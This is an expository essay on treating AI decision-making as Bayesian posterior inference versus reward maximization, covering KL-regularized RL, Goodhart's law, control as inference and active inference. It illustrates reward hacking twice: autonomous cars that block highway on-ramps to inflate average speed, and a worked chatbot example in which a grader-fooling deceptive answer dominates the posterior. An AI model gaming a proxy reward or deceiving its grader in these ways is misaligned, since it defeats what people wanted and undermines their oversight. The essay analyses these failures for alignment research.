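# Posterior inference versus objective maximization as a framing for advanced AI

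## What maximizing an objective and inferring a posterior mean

Objective maximization and posterior inference are two ways of describing how an AI system decides what to do. In objective maximization, designers supply a numerical score and the system looks for the action, or the rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected score. In posterior inference, the system starts with a probability distribution over possibilities and revises it using evidence. Reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, is normally framed as maximization. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, use inference instead, because a score is almost always an imperfect measure of what people want, and hard maximization tends to find the cases where the measure is wrong.

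### Scores, policies and proxies

A reward function gives a number to each combination of a situation and an action. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, so shorter commutes score higher. A policy assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For example, a car might let a merging car in nine times out of ten and hold position otherwise. RL searches for the policy with the highest return, which is the expected reward added up over time, with later rewards counting for less.

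The true reward is what people want, which here is a shorter commute. Designers can rarely write the true reward down in full, so they give the system a measurable stand-in, called a proxy reward. A traffic engineer might pick average vehicle speed. Laidlaw and colleagues count a score as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, meaning some trusted pattern of behavior. Average speed qualifies because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes when people drive as they normally do.

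Actions usually have uncertain results, so a maximizer needs a way to score gambles. The standard score is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability given the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker takes the umbrella.

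### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

The walker's 0.6 is a prior, a belief before the evidence. Suppose the walker now looks out of the window and sees a clear sky. The likelihood is how probable each hypothesis makes that observation; say that a clear morning comes before 20 percent of rainy afternoons and 60 percent of dry ones. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. What comes out is the posterior, the belief after the evidence:

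P(rain | clear sky) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3

The hypothesis space is the set of possibilities to which the prior gives nonzero probability. Here it contains only "rain" and "no rain". If the walker should have listed hail separately but didn't, no amount of evidence could raise its probability above zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q it is

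D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Take a base policy that chooses between two replies with equal probability. A new policy that gives one of them 90 percent of the time lies 0.37 nats away (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms), and a policy that always gives it lies 0.69 nats away. A policy that now and then gives some other reply, to which the base policy assigns no probability, is infinitely far away.

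### Why a posterior does not settle what to do

With the chance of rain down to 1/3, leaving the umbrella at home scores 2/3 × 10, about 6.7, against 5 for taking it, so the walker leaves it. This follows standard Bayesian decision theory, in which one first infers the probabilities and then maximizes expected utility. Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics* describes decisions as "the other ingredient" of the Bayesian system, after estimation, prediction and model selection. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford present the same method using losses, which are utilities with the sign flipped, so the best decision is the one with the smallest average loss over the posterior.

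The posterior determines a choice only once someone adds a utility or a loss. *Notes (Decision making)* (Gutmann, 2025) lists the best guess at an unknown number under several losses. It is the posterior mean under squared error, the median under absolute error, and the single most probable value if only an exact guess counts. For example, a shipment might have a 40 percent chance of arriving on time, a 35 percent chance of being one day late and a 25 percent chance of being ten days late. Three people who agree on these probabilities but each use a different one of these losses would forecast delays of 2.85 days, 1 day and 0 days, respectively. Utilities have the same effect in the umbrella example. If the chance of rain stays at 0.6 and the outcomes keep their ranking, but are valued at 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 compared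 with 4 for taking it.

Maximizing reward in an unfamiliar environment already requires inference, as O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) point out in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. In their smallest example, an agent repeatedly chooses from a list of actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 or −2, and the agent does not know which. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. If the number of rounds times the probability that action 2 gives 2 exceeds 3, the best plan is to try action 2 once and then stay with whichever of actions 1 and 2 gives more. To find that plan, the agent needs a prior and must reason about what it will have learned after each possible result. The tree of these possibilities grows exponentially in larger problems, so practical reinforcement learning relies on approximations.

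The proposals differ in where they use inference and in what they leave to be maximized afterwards, so asking whether a design infers or maximizes does little to tell them apart.

### Three uses of inference

Discussions of the subject often conflate inference about what people want, inference that selects the system's own actions, and inference only about what is true.

The main proposals that treat human wishes as the unknown are inverse reward design and assistance games. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, in which a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer had in mind. In an assistance game, a machine works alongside a person whose goals it has to learn. Both proposals replace a fixed reward with a posterior over rewards, and both still need a planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues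 chose a risk-averse one. In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot plans by maximizing expected reward under the posterior. Both planners still maximize an objective, though they are uncertain what the true reward is.

When inference is used to select actions, the system instead assumes that things turn out well and computes which actions are probable on that assumption. Levine (2018) sets out this general framework, called control as inference, in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. KL-regularized RL, a common way to train chatbots on human ratings, belongs to the same family. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They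 show that the resulting posterior is exactly the policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the pretrained model, so in this case inference and maximization have the same target. Active inference, a framework from neuroscience and cognitive science, also belongs to this family. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) describe its agents as having goals in the form of prior preferences over states or observations, with no separate reward. These agents plan by what *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) calls "reasoning backward" from preferred outcomes to the policies most likely to produce them.

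The walker's posterior is a belief about the weather, which the afternoon will prove right or wrong, but a posterior over actions need not be a belief about anything. An example from O'Donoghue and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose there are ten actions, eight filler actions each give a reward of 0.9, and the agent thinks action 2 is equally likely to give 2 or −2. The agent's probability that action 2 is best is then 0.5. The usual control-as-inference formula weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward, which is zero for action 2, so it gives action 2 a probability of about 4 percent. An agent that follows the formula will seldom try the one action worth learning about. O'Donoghue and colleagues fix this with a small modification to the framework, but the example shows that the virtues of Bayesian belief do not automatically carry over to a distribution over actions.

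*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defends Scientist AI, a design that makes inferences only about what is true. Its core is a predictor trained to estimate how probable statements are, with no reward for the effects of its predictions. The system still needs a rule for deciding which answers to release, and separate code makes that rule visible by setting an explicit limit on predicted harm.

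### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The case for any of these designs depends heavily on how proxies behave when they are optimized. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) trace through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

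In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the option with the highest proxy score also favors options with lucky noise. Height helps in basketball, but in Garrabrant's example the best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, an option with a proxy score of 4 has an average true value of 2. The highest-scoring option is still the best bet, but on average it is worth less than its score. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four forms and the hardest to avoid.

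In the *extremal* case, the proxy takes extreme values in situations unlike those in which it looked good. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the autonomous cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely and average speed rose while drivers on the ramps sat there indefinitely. The median true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the base policy. This is reward hacking, which means scoring high on the proxy reward without doing what people wanted. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic had contained almost no evidence about this situation.

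In the *causal* form, someone acts on the measure directly instead of through the goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure without teaching anyone anything. Garrabrant's test for this form is whether it goes away when one only samples cases that already have high scores and does nothing to produce them. It is less clear how far that helps a system that must act in the world.

In the *adversarial* case, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. In one story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant leave open whether the story is true.

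The forms often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. This objection has some merit, since regressional error alone gives no reason to optimize less. Majka and El-Mhamdi sort cases by how badly they end. In the benign case, the proxy loses its correlation with the goal but the goal keeps rising. In the weak case, the goal stays short of its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

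Their mathematics also raises a problem for the inference framing. They model optimization by conditioning, which means keeping only the cases in which the proxy exceeds some threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit. Conditioning itself therefore makes the proxy fail, so a system doesn't escape Goodhart's law just by conditioning on a high score instead of maximizing it.

Each proposal therefore raises two questions. The first is which value judgments enter through the prior. A designer who infers human wishes has to choose which reward functions are possible and how probable each is at the start, and an active inference agent's preferences are a probability distribution that someone wrote down. Even for a predictor that deals only in facts, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could engineer the prior so that the posterior steers events toward harm. The second question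 is whether using inference for part of the task eliminates Goodhart failures or moves them into the prior, the likelihood, or the decision rule that turns a posterior into an action.

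## Choosing actions by conditioning on success

To set up control as inference, Levine starts with a model of how actions lead from one situation to the next and adds a yes-or-no event to each time step. The event means that the step was optimal, and its probability rises with the reward r:

P(optimal | situation, action) = exp(r/β)

The temperature β > 0 sets how quickly this probability falls as the reward falls. The system then conditions on every step being optimal and uses Bayes' rule to compute which actions it probably took.

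Suppose a driver is equally likely to take either of two roads, and the reward is minus the hours of travel: −1 for the short road and −3 for the long one. At β = 1, the optimality event has a probability of 0.37 on the short road and 0.05 on the long one, so the posterior probability of taking the short road is 88 percent. At β = 0.5, it is 98 percent.

Over many steps the rewards add up inside the exponential, so the posterior probability of a whole sequence of situations and actions is proportional to its prior probability times exp(total reward/β). To get a policy, Levine works backward from the last step and computes, for each situation and action, the probability that everything from there on is optimal. The logarithms of these probabilities correspond to the value estimates in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that a soft maximum, ln Σ exp(·), replaces the hard one. Levine credits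 the idea to earlier work by Todorov, Toussaint, Ziebart and Kappen, who published it under names such as maximum entropy reinforcement learning and KL-divergence control.

### One objective with two descriptions

The same construction covers KL-regularized RL for a chatbot. Let x be a complete reply, π0(x) its probability under the base policy, π(x) its probability under the policy in training, and D the KL divergence. Training maximizes

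J(π) = E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π0),

where E is the average over replies drawn from π. Four steps of algebra turn this into a statement about a posterior.

1. Write both terms as one average under π:

   J(π) = Σ π(x) [r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π0(x))]

2. Because r(x) equals β ln exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

   J(π) = −β Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / (π0(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

3. The denominator is a prior multiplied by a weight, and it does not add up to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

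   π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

4. Replace the denominator in step 2 with Z π*(x) and take the constant out of the sum:

   J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*)

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so only π* has the highest possible score. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same optimum by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to one.

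In the Bayesian description, π0 is the prior, exp(r/β) the likelihood, π* the posterior, and Z the overall probability of the optimality event. J/β never exceeds ln Z, and raising it brings π closer to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. When a posterior is too hard to compute, they search a family of simpler distributions for the one nearest the posterior. Here the family is the set of distributions the neural network can represent.

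The identity holds exactly at the optimum, but real training stops short of it. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, says that training on human ratings amounts to conditioning "in the limit". The algebra does not establish the stronger claim that the resulting chatbots are best understood as conditioned versions of their base models.

### The case for the inference reading

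Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian description is better for language models. Without the KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring reply, because any probability assigned to another reply lowers the average score. This outcome, which they call distribution collapse, would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible reply. Earlier experiments on translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code had found that text became less fluent and less varied under reward maximization.

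Collapse can be acceptable. Someone who wants a document translated usually wants the best translation, not a random good one. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. A defender of maximization could still say that anyone who values variety should include it in the reward, for instance by scoring ten replies as a batch. I think collapse is a strong argument against a reward that scores replies one at a time, but a weaker one against maximization in general.

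They also argue that Bayesian methods separate modeling, which is deciding what distribution the system should have, from inference, which is finding a way to sample from it. If a chatbot must never curse, for example, the target can be the base policy with every cursing reply set to probability zero and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. Engineers could then train a network toward that target, or leave the base model alone and discard cursing replies as they appear. Both methods aim at the same posterior. The separation also helps engineers diagnose bad replies, which may come from a bad target or from a poor approximation to a good one.

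Korbak and colleagues also offer a "double dissociation" argument. Reinforcement learning without KL minimization leads to degenerate text, while KL minimization works well without reinforcement learning. Their evidence for the second claim is Generative Distributional Control, a method that specifies a target distribution π* and minimizes D(π*‖π), reversing the order of the distributions in the identity above. With the order reversed, the objective is no longer equivalent to reinforcement learning, yet its results are comparable to those of KL-regularized RL. They conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

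Korbak and colleagues accept that one can always fold the penalty into the reward and treat the whole objective as maximization. The new reward is r(x) + β[ln π0(x) − ln π(x)], which, unusually, depends on the policy being trained. They object that the reinforcement learning view gives no reason to choose this reward, whereas the Bayesian view derives it. But they say their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

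### Why exp(r/β) is not an ordinary likelihood

The walker saw a clear sky through the window, but nobody observes that a reply is optimal. The model has not written the reply yet, and optimality is an event only because a designer defined it as one. Fan therefore calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and π* a Gibbs posterior, which generalizes Bayes' rule by using a score in place of the probability of data.

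The optimality event contributes little, since deleting it and multiplying the prior directly by the weights exp(r/β) gives the same policy. Keeping the event requires that rewards never be positive, because exp(r/β) is then a probability and cannot exceed one. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them meets this requirement. Levine describes the choice between subtracting and deleting the event as a matter of notation.

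In Korbak's example, the likelihood is an actual probability. There, r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that reply x is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, Z is the fraction of the base model's replies that are inoffensive, and π* is the base model conditioned on being inoffensive. But this only works at β = 1. An engineer who lowers β to get better scores is in effect counting one judgment many times. At β = 0.1, the weight becomes the tenth power of the probability, as if ten independent judges had all cleared the reply. A reply with a 90 percent chance of being inoffensive is favored over one with a 60 percent chance by a factor of 1.5 at β = 1 and by a factor of 58 at β = 0.1.

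Korbak also tested a method that conditions on recorded data. A scoring program labels passages of training text as good or bad, the model learns which text goes with which label, and users later sample with the "good" label in front. On a task about leaking personal information, a model trained this way from the start finished with a misalignment score of 0.0013, where lower is better. The best model that began with ordinary training and received feedback only in the second half scored 0.0018. The label is an observation, so the likelihood is an ordinary one. But the label records the scorer's verdict, so conditioning on it is only as good as the scorer. Human verdicts are noisy too. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which people rating replies agreed with one another 68 and 72 percent of the time.

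### What the posterior maximizes, and at what temperature

The identity works in both directions, so computing π* also means maximizing J. Any policy π that gives some probability to every reply the base policy can produce is both the exact posterior and the exact maximizer of J for the reward r(x) = β ln[π(x)/π0(x)]. The useful questions are therefore about the reward, the prior and the temperature.

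The temperature matters a great deal, as a small example shows. Suppose a chatbot can give one of three answers. The base policy gives a plain answer with probability 0.9, a careful answer with probability 0.099 and a deceptive answer with probability 0.001. The grader gives them rewards of 1, 2 and 10, because the deceptive answer fools it. At β = 2, the products of prior and weight are

- plain: 0.9 × e^0.5 = 1.484
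- careful: 0.099 × e^1 = 0.269
- deceptive: 0.001 × e^5 = 0.148

The products add up to Z = 1.901, so the deceptive answer gets a probability of 0.148/1.901, or about 8 percent. At β = 1 the products are 2.446, 0.732 and 22.026, and the deceptive answer gets 87 percent.

| Temperature β | Plain answer | Careful answer | Deceptive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.8% | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 14.2% | 7.8% |
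| 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% |
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Every row is an exact posterior, so the deceptive answers don't come from approximation error. At β = 1, a policy that always deceives has a score J of 10 − ln 1000, or 3.09, and the posterior scores 3.23, so the two are nearly tied on the objective that is supposed to distinguish inference from maximization. At β = 2 they are far apart, at −3.8 and 1.3. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much reward should outweigh how much prior, which is a value judgment.

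The problem is clearer if we read the weights as probabilities, after subtracting 10 from every reward so that none is positive. At β = 1, the deceptive answer then has probability 1 of being "optimal", and the plain answer has a probability of about 1 in 8,100. No reasonable person would think the plain answer's chance is that low. Conditioning on success uses whatever probabilities the grader's rewards imply, even when they are wrong.

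Levine points out that the solution approaches that of standard reinforcement learning as the temperature goes to zero. The two differ when several replies tie for the highest reward. Under plain maximization, any mixture of the tied replies is optimal, whereas the limit of the posterior keeps them in the proportions that the base policy gave them. If a checker gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to everything else, a very low temperature yields the base model conditioned on being correct, with its variety of correct solutions intact. This is the most favorable case for the inference reading, but it requires a checker that never rewards an incorrect solution.

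### Optimism when outcomes depend on chance

So far each action has had one known result. When results depend on luck, conditioning on success goes wrong in a different way, even if the reward is perfect.

Compare a sure reward of 1 with a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 0.3, so a maximizer of expected reward takes the sure thing. Conditioning compares the probability of the optimality event under each action. At β = 1, the logarithms of the two weights are

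- sure reward: ln e^1 = 1
- gamble: ln(0.9 × e^0 + 0.1 × e^3) = ln 2.91 = 1.07

With equal priors, the posterior slightly favors the gamble. The exponential is so steep that the rare good outcome dominates the average and losses hardly count. If the prize were 3.4, the gamble would score at least 1.09 however bad the result was the other nine times in ten.

The reason is that Bayes' rule updates beliefs about everything that might explain the success, including luck. Given that the gamble was taken and that it was "optimal", the posterior probability of winning is 2.01/2.91, or 69 percent, although the true chance is 10 percent. Levine describes this as an assumption that the agent can influence the world's dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. An agent that assumes this will take extreme risks, which can end in disaster.

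Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed, so that the approximating distribution must use the true probabilities of events in the world and only the policy may change. The value of an action then becomes its reward plus the expected value of the next situation, with no exponential around the chance outcomes. In the example, the gamble's weight is e^0.3 and the sure reward's is e^1, so the sure reward gets 67 percent and the gamble 33 percent. Levine shows that this is structured variational inference, a standard technique that restricts the form of the approximation. But exact conditioning still gives the reckless answer, and the repaired method avoids it because the restriction puts expected reward back in.

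The repair corrects exact conditioning's tendency to give too much credit to luck, but it does not handle every kind of uncertainty. In the ten-action example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, the repaired agent would still neglect the action worth learning about, because it undervalues information.

The luck problem affects agents that use websites and other tools, but not a chatbot writing a single reply, because adding a word to a text has only one result. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) samples from the posterior for such agents without retraining the underlying model. The method runs 15 attempts in parallel, estimates partway through how promising each one is, drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. In the paper's derivation, the promise of a situation is ln E[exp(future reward/β)]. This is the optimistic form, because the average also covers the environment's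 chance events. In practice, the method trains its estimator on plain sums of future reward, so the estimator learns something closer to an ordinary average.

On a simulated shopping task, an agent built on the open model Llama-3.2-11B scored 0.159 with one attempt, 0.562 when Hwang and colleagues kept the best of 15 independent attempts, and 0.625 with their method. Both 15-attempt methods select the highest-scoring attempt, which is a form of maximization, and most of the gain came from that step. On a crafting game with the stronger GPT-5.1, their method scored 0.790, below the 0.889 from keeping the best of 15. They suspect that it mistakenly dropped some promising attempts. An agent can also discard unlucky attempts without consequence in a simulator, but not after it has spent someone's money.

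### Experiments on matching and maximizing

Two recent sets of experiments compare training toward a reward-weighted distribution with training to maximize reward. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as a shift from reward maximization to "reward distribution matching". At the exact posterior, ln Z + ln π(x) equals r(x)/β + ln π0(x) for every reply x. FlowRL trains the language model, along with a small network that estimates ln Z, to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. The paper compares FlowRL with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of training steps.

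With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3 for PPO, 38.3 for GRPO and 22.7 for the model before training. It trailed PPO on AIME 2024 (24.0 against 26.9) and both PPO and GRPO on AMC 2023. It led on all three coding benchmarks, though by smaller margins over PPO on LiveCodeBench (37.4 against 35.1) and HumanEval+ (83.3 against 82.3). When another language model judged how varied the solutions were, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next most varied method.

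These are good results for the method, but they are weaker evidence about inference versus maximization. Zhu and colleagues prove in an appendix that their objective amounts to maximizing reward plus entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is, with a term for staying near the base model. GRPO, as they write it, already has a KL penalty. Implementation details also matter a lot. On a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6 percent against GRPO's 32.5, but dropped to 26.7 without a correction for training on slightly outdated samples. FlowRL also divides log-probabilities by the length of the reply to keep training stable, so the exact posterior no longer makes the gap zero.

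Their temperature test is more informative. They write the weight as exp(βr), so their β is the inverse of the one used here. In the smaller model, accuracy was 31.3 percent at a temperature of 1/5, 34.4 at 1/10, 35.6 at 1/15 and 35.1 at 1/30. Raising the temperature above 1/15, which gives the base model more weight, lowered accuracy, and at 1/5 the distribution-matching method fell below GRPO.

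Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, designed a cleaner comparison, with one training program and four objectives:

- pure task reward, with no KL penalty
- the base model's own log-probability as the reward, which favors its most probable reply and which they call distribution sharpening
- a tempered version of the base model, with its probabilities raised to a power and no task reward
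- a tilted posterior, which multiplies the base model, tempered or not, by exp(r/β)

The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved on a single try at the end of training. The posterior in the last row uses the untempered base model and β = 0.0001.

| Training objective | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
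| Distribution sharpening | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Pure task reward | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |
| Tilted posterior | 45.3 | 35.8 | 16.0 |

The posterior did best on two of the three competitions. Its lead on AIME 2024 is small for a test of only 30 problems, and it shrinks to 45.3 against 43.4 percent when comparing each method's best checkpoint. The lead also came at a temperature of β = 0.0001, where the prior has almost no effect on the choice between right and wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this temperature multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10,000. At β = 0.01, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 36.9 percent, lower than with pure maximization. Mittal and colleagues found that relying on the task reward alone worked best on easier problems.

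Sharpening failed because it maximized a reply's total probability under the base model. Each additional word lowers that probability, so the most probable replies tend to be very short. The training reward kept rising while accuracy improved and then fell. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems went from 38.2 percent to 1.9 percent. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the length of replies during training, accuracy ended at 44.5 percent, which supports their explanation. The probabilities a model assigns to text can evidently be a bad proxy, just as an external reward can.

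These results weaken one half of the double dissociation, because pure reward maximization did not produce degenerate output. It raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 tries from 45.6 to 66.7 percent, so the model had not collapsed onto a few fixed attempts. The tilted posterior reached 71.1 percent. Mittal and colleagues also cite several large training projects that got better results without a KL penalty.

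The likely reason is that the reward came from a program that compares a final answer with the answer key. Such a program is hard to game, so optimizing hard for its score mostly produces more correct answers. Mittal and colleagues note that the ordinary KL penalty has attracted most interest in tasks without such a check, where reward hacking is a danger. None of the mathematics experiments included anything like the deceptive answer with a reward of 10, so they don't show how well a posterior resists one.

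## Active inference and goals written as expectations

Control as inference starts from a reward. Active inference replaces the reward with a probability distribution over what the agent will experience, and the agent acts to make its experience fit that distribution. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed the framework as a theory of the brain, and other researchers have since applied it to robots and simulated agents. Active inference grew out of the free energy principle, the claim that self-organizing systems such as animals act to minimize a measure of surprise.

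### Free energy as a score for beliefs

An active inference agent has a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden states of the world and the observations they produce. The walker with the umbrella has a very small model, which gives a clear sky a probability of 0.36. The surprise of a clear sky is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.02 nats.

Larger models call for variational inference, in which the agent adjusts an approximate belief Q over the states s to make the variational free energy as low as it can:

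F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)]

Here o is the observation. F equals the surprise plus the KL divergence of Q from the exact posterior, so it is smallest when Q is the posterior. If the walker ignores the sky and still puts the chance of rain at 0.6, F is 1.17. Revising the chance to 1/3 lowers F to 1.02. The walker's wish to stay dry does not affect F.

### Expected free energy as a score for plans

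The goal enters when the agent plans. Designers write down "prior preferences", a distribution C(o) that gives high probability to the outcomes they want. The agent then scores each plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, by its expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it as

G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o)‖Q(s))],

where E averages over the outcomes the agent predicts, Q(s) is its belief about the hidden state under the plan, and Q(s|o) is its belief after seeing the outcome. The first term is small when preferred outcomes are likely. The second subtracts the expected information gain, so a plan can make up for worse outcomes by teaching the agent something. Lower scores are better.

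Suppose a delivery robot can arrive on time or late. Plan A is a familiar route that always gets it there on time and teaches it nothing. Plan B is a shortcut that is equally likely to be open or blocked. The robot arrives on time if it is open and late if it is blocked, so the result settles the question and yields ln 2, or 0.693, nats of information. With preferences of 0.9 for on time and 0.1 for late, the scores are

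- plan A: −ln 0.9 = 0.105
- plan B: −(0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1) − ln 2 = 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511

The robot takes the familiar route. If its preferences are softened to 0.6 and 0.4, plan A scores 0.511 and plan B scores 0.020, so the robot tries the shortcut. Its choice switches when the preference for arriving on time is exactly 0.8. The roads and the robot's knowledge of them are unchanged, so the sharpness of the preferences alone determines how much risk of lateness the robot accepts to gain knowledge.

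For comparison, plan C is a route with random traffic, which makes the robot late half the time and teaches it nothing.

| Preferences (on time, late) | Plan A: familiar route | Plan B: informative shortcut | Plan C: random traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.020 | 0.714 |

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that expected free energy can also be written as the sum of "risk", the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, and "ambiguity", the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. Plans A and B have no ambiguity, so their scores equal their risk. Plan B scores better in the second row because a 50–50 split is closer to 60–40 than a certainty is. A designer might write 0.6 to express a mild liking for punctuality, but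 the formula treats it as a target probability and penalizes a plan that is always on time for exceeding it.

To choose a plan from these scores, the standard method first gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G). With the sharper preferences and only plans A and B to choose from, plan A gets 60 percent. A robot that picks the most probable plan will always take the familiar route, while one that samples from the distribution will try the shortcut on two days in five, on average.

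### Whether this differs from maximizing reward

Researchers disagree about how much the missing reward matters. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents active inference as a form of control as inference that does not require an explicit reward function. Torresan and colleagues reply, in effect, that specifying the preferences amounts to designing a reward function. The algebra supports their view, because if we call ln C(o) the reward, minimizing G means maximizing expected reward plus information gain. The robot's preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 are then rewards of −0.105 and −2.303.

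In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) instead build the preferences C from a reward r. They make C proportional to exp(r/β), where β is this report's symbol for the temperature, and let β go to zero. They prove that, in this limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent picks one that leaves its future states as spread out as possible. The proof assumes that the agent knows the reward and how its actions change the world, and that its inference is exact.

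Even in this limit, the standard scheme is guaranteed to choose the best action only when planning one step ahead. Suppose one door leads at random to one of two rooms, each with a left and a right button. The left button gives a reward of 1 in one room, the right button gives 1 in the other, and the wrong button gives nothing. A second door gives 0.7 for certain. An agent that looks at the room before pressing a button gets 1 every time. But the standard scheme evaluates sequences fixed in advance, such as "first door, then left button". Those sequences average only 0.5, so an agent using the scheme takes the second door. A recursive version called sophisticated inference works backward from the last decision and lets later actions depend on what the agent finds. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this version finds the reward-maximizing actions over any finite horizon,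 so the better planner is also closer to ordinary reward maximization.

At higher temperatures, only the information term remains distinctive. Its supporters say that curiosity follows from the free energy principle and needs no separate bonus. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley dispute the derivation. When they extend variational free energy to future observations in what they consider the most natural way, information gain has the opposite sign and becomes a penalty. Subtracting the information gain from their quantity gives expected free energy, so they conclude that curiosity is there "by construction". In the robot example, their quantity is 1.204 for the shortcut under the sharper preferences and 0.714 under the softer ones, so it favors the familiar route both times. They don't object to using expected free energy, but they propose replacing it with the divergence between the future the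 agent predicts and the one it desires, which keeps the curiosity.

The foundations of active inference are still unsettled. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried to derive four published versions of the expected free energy formula from a single definition. Of their two candidate definitions, one yields all four versions but has not yet been rigorously justified, while the other has a justification but yields only two.

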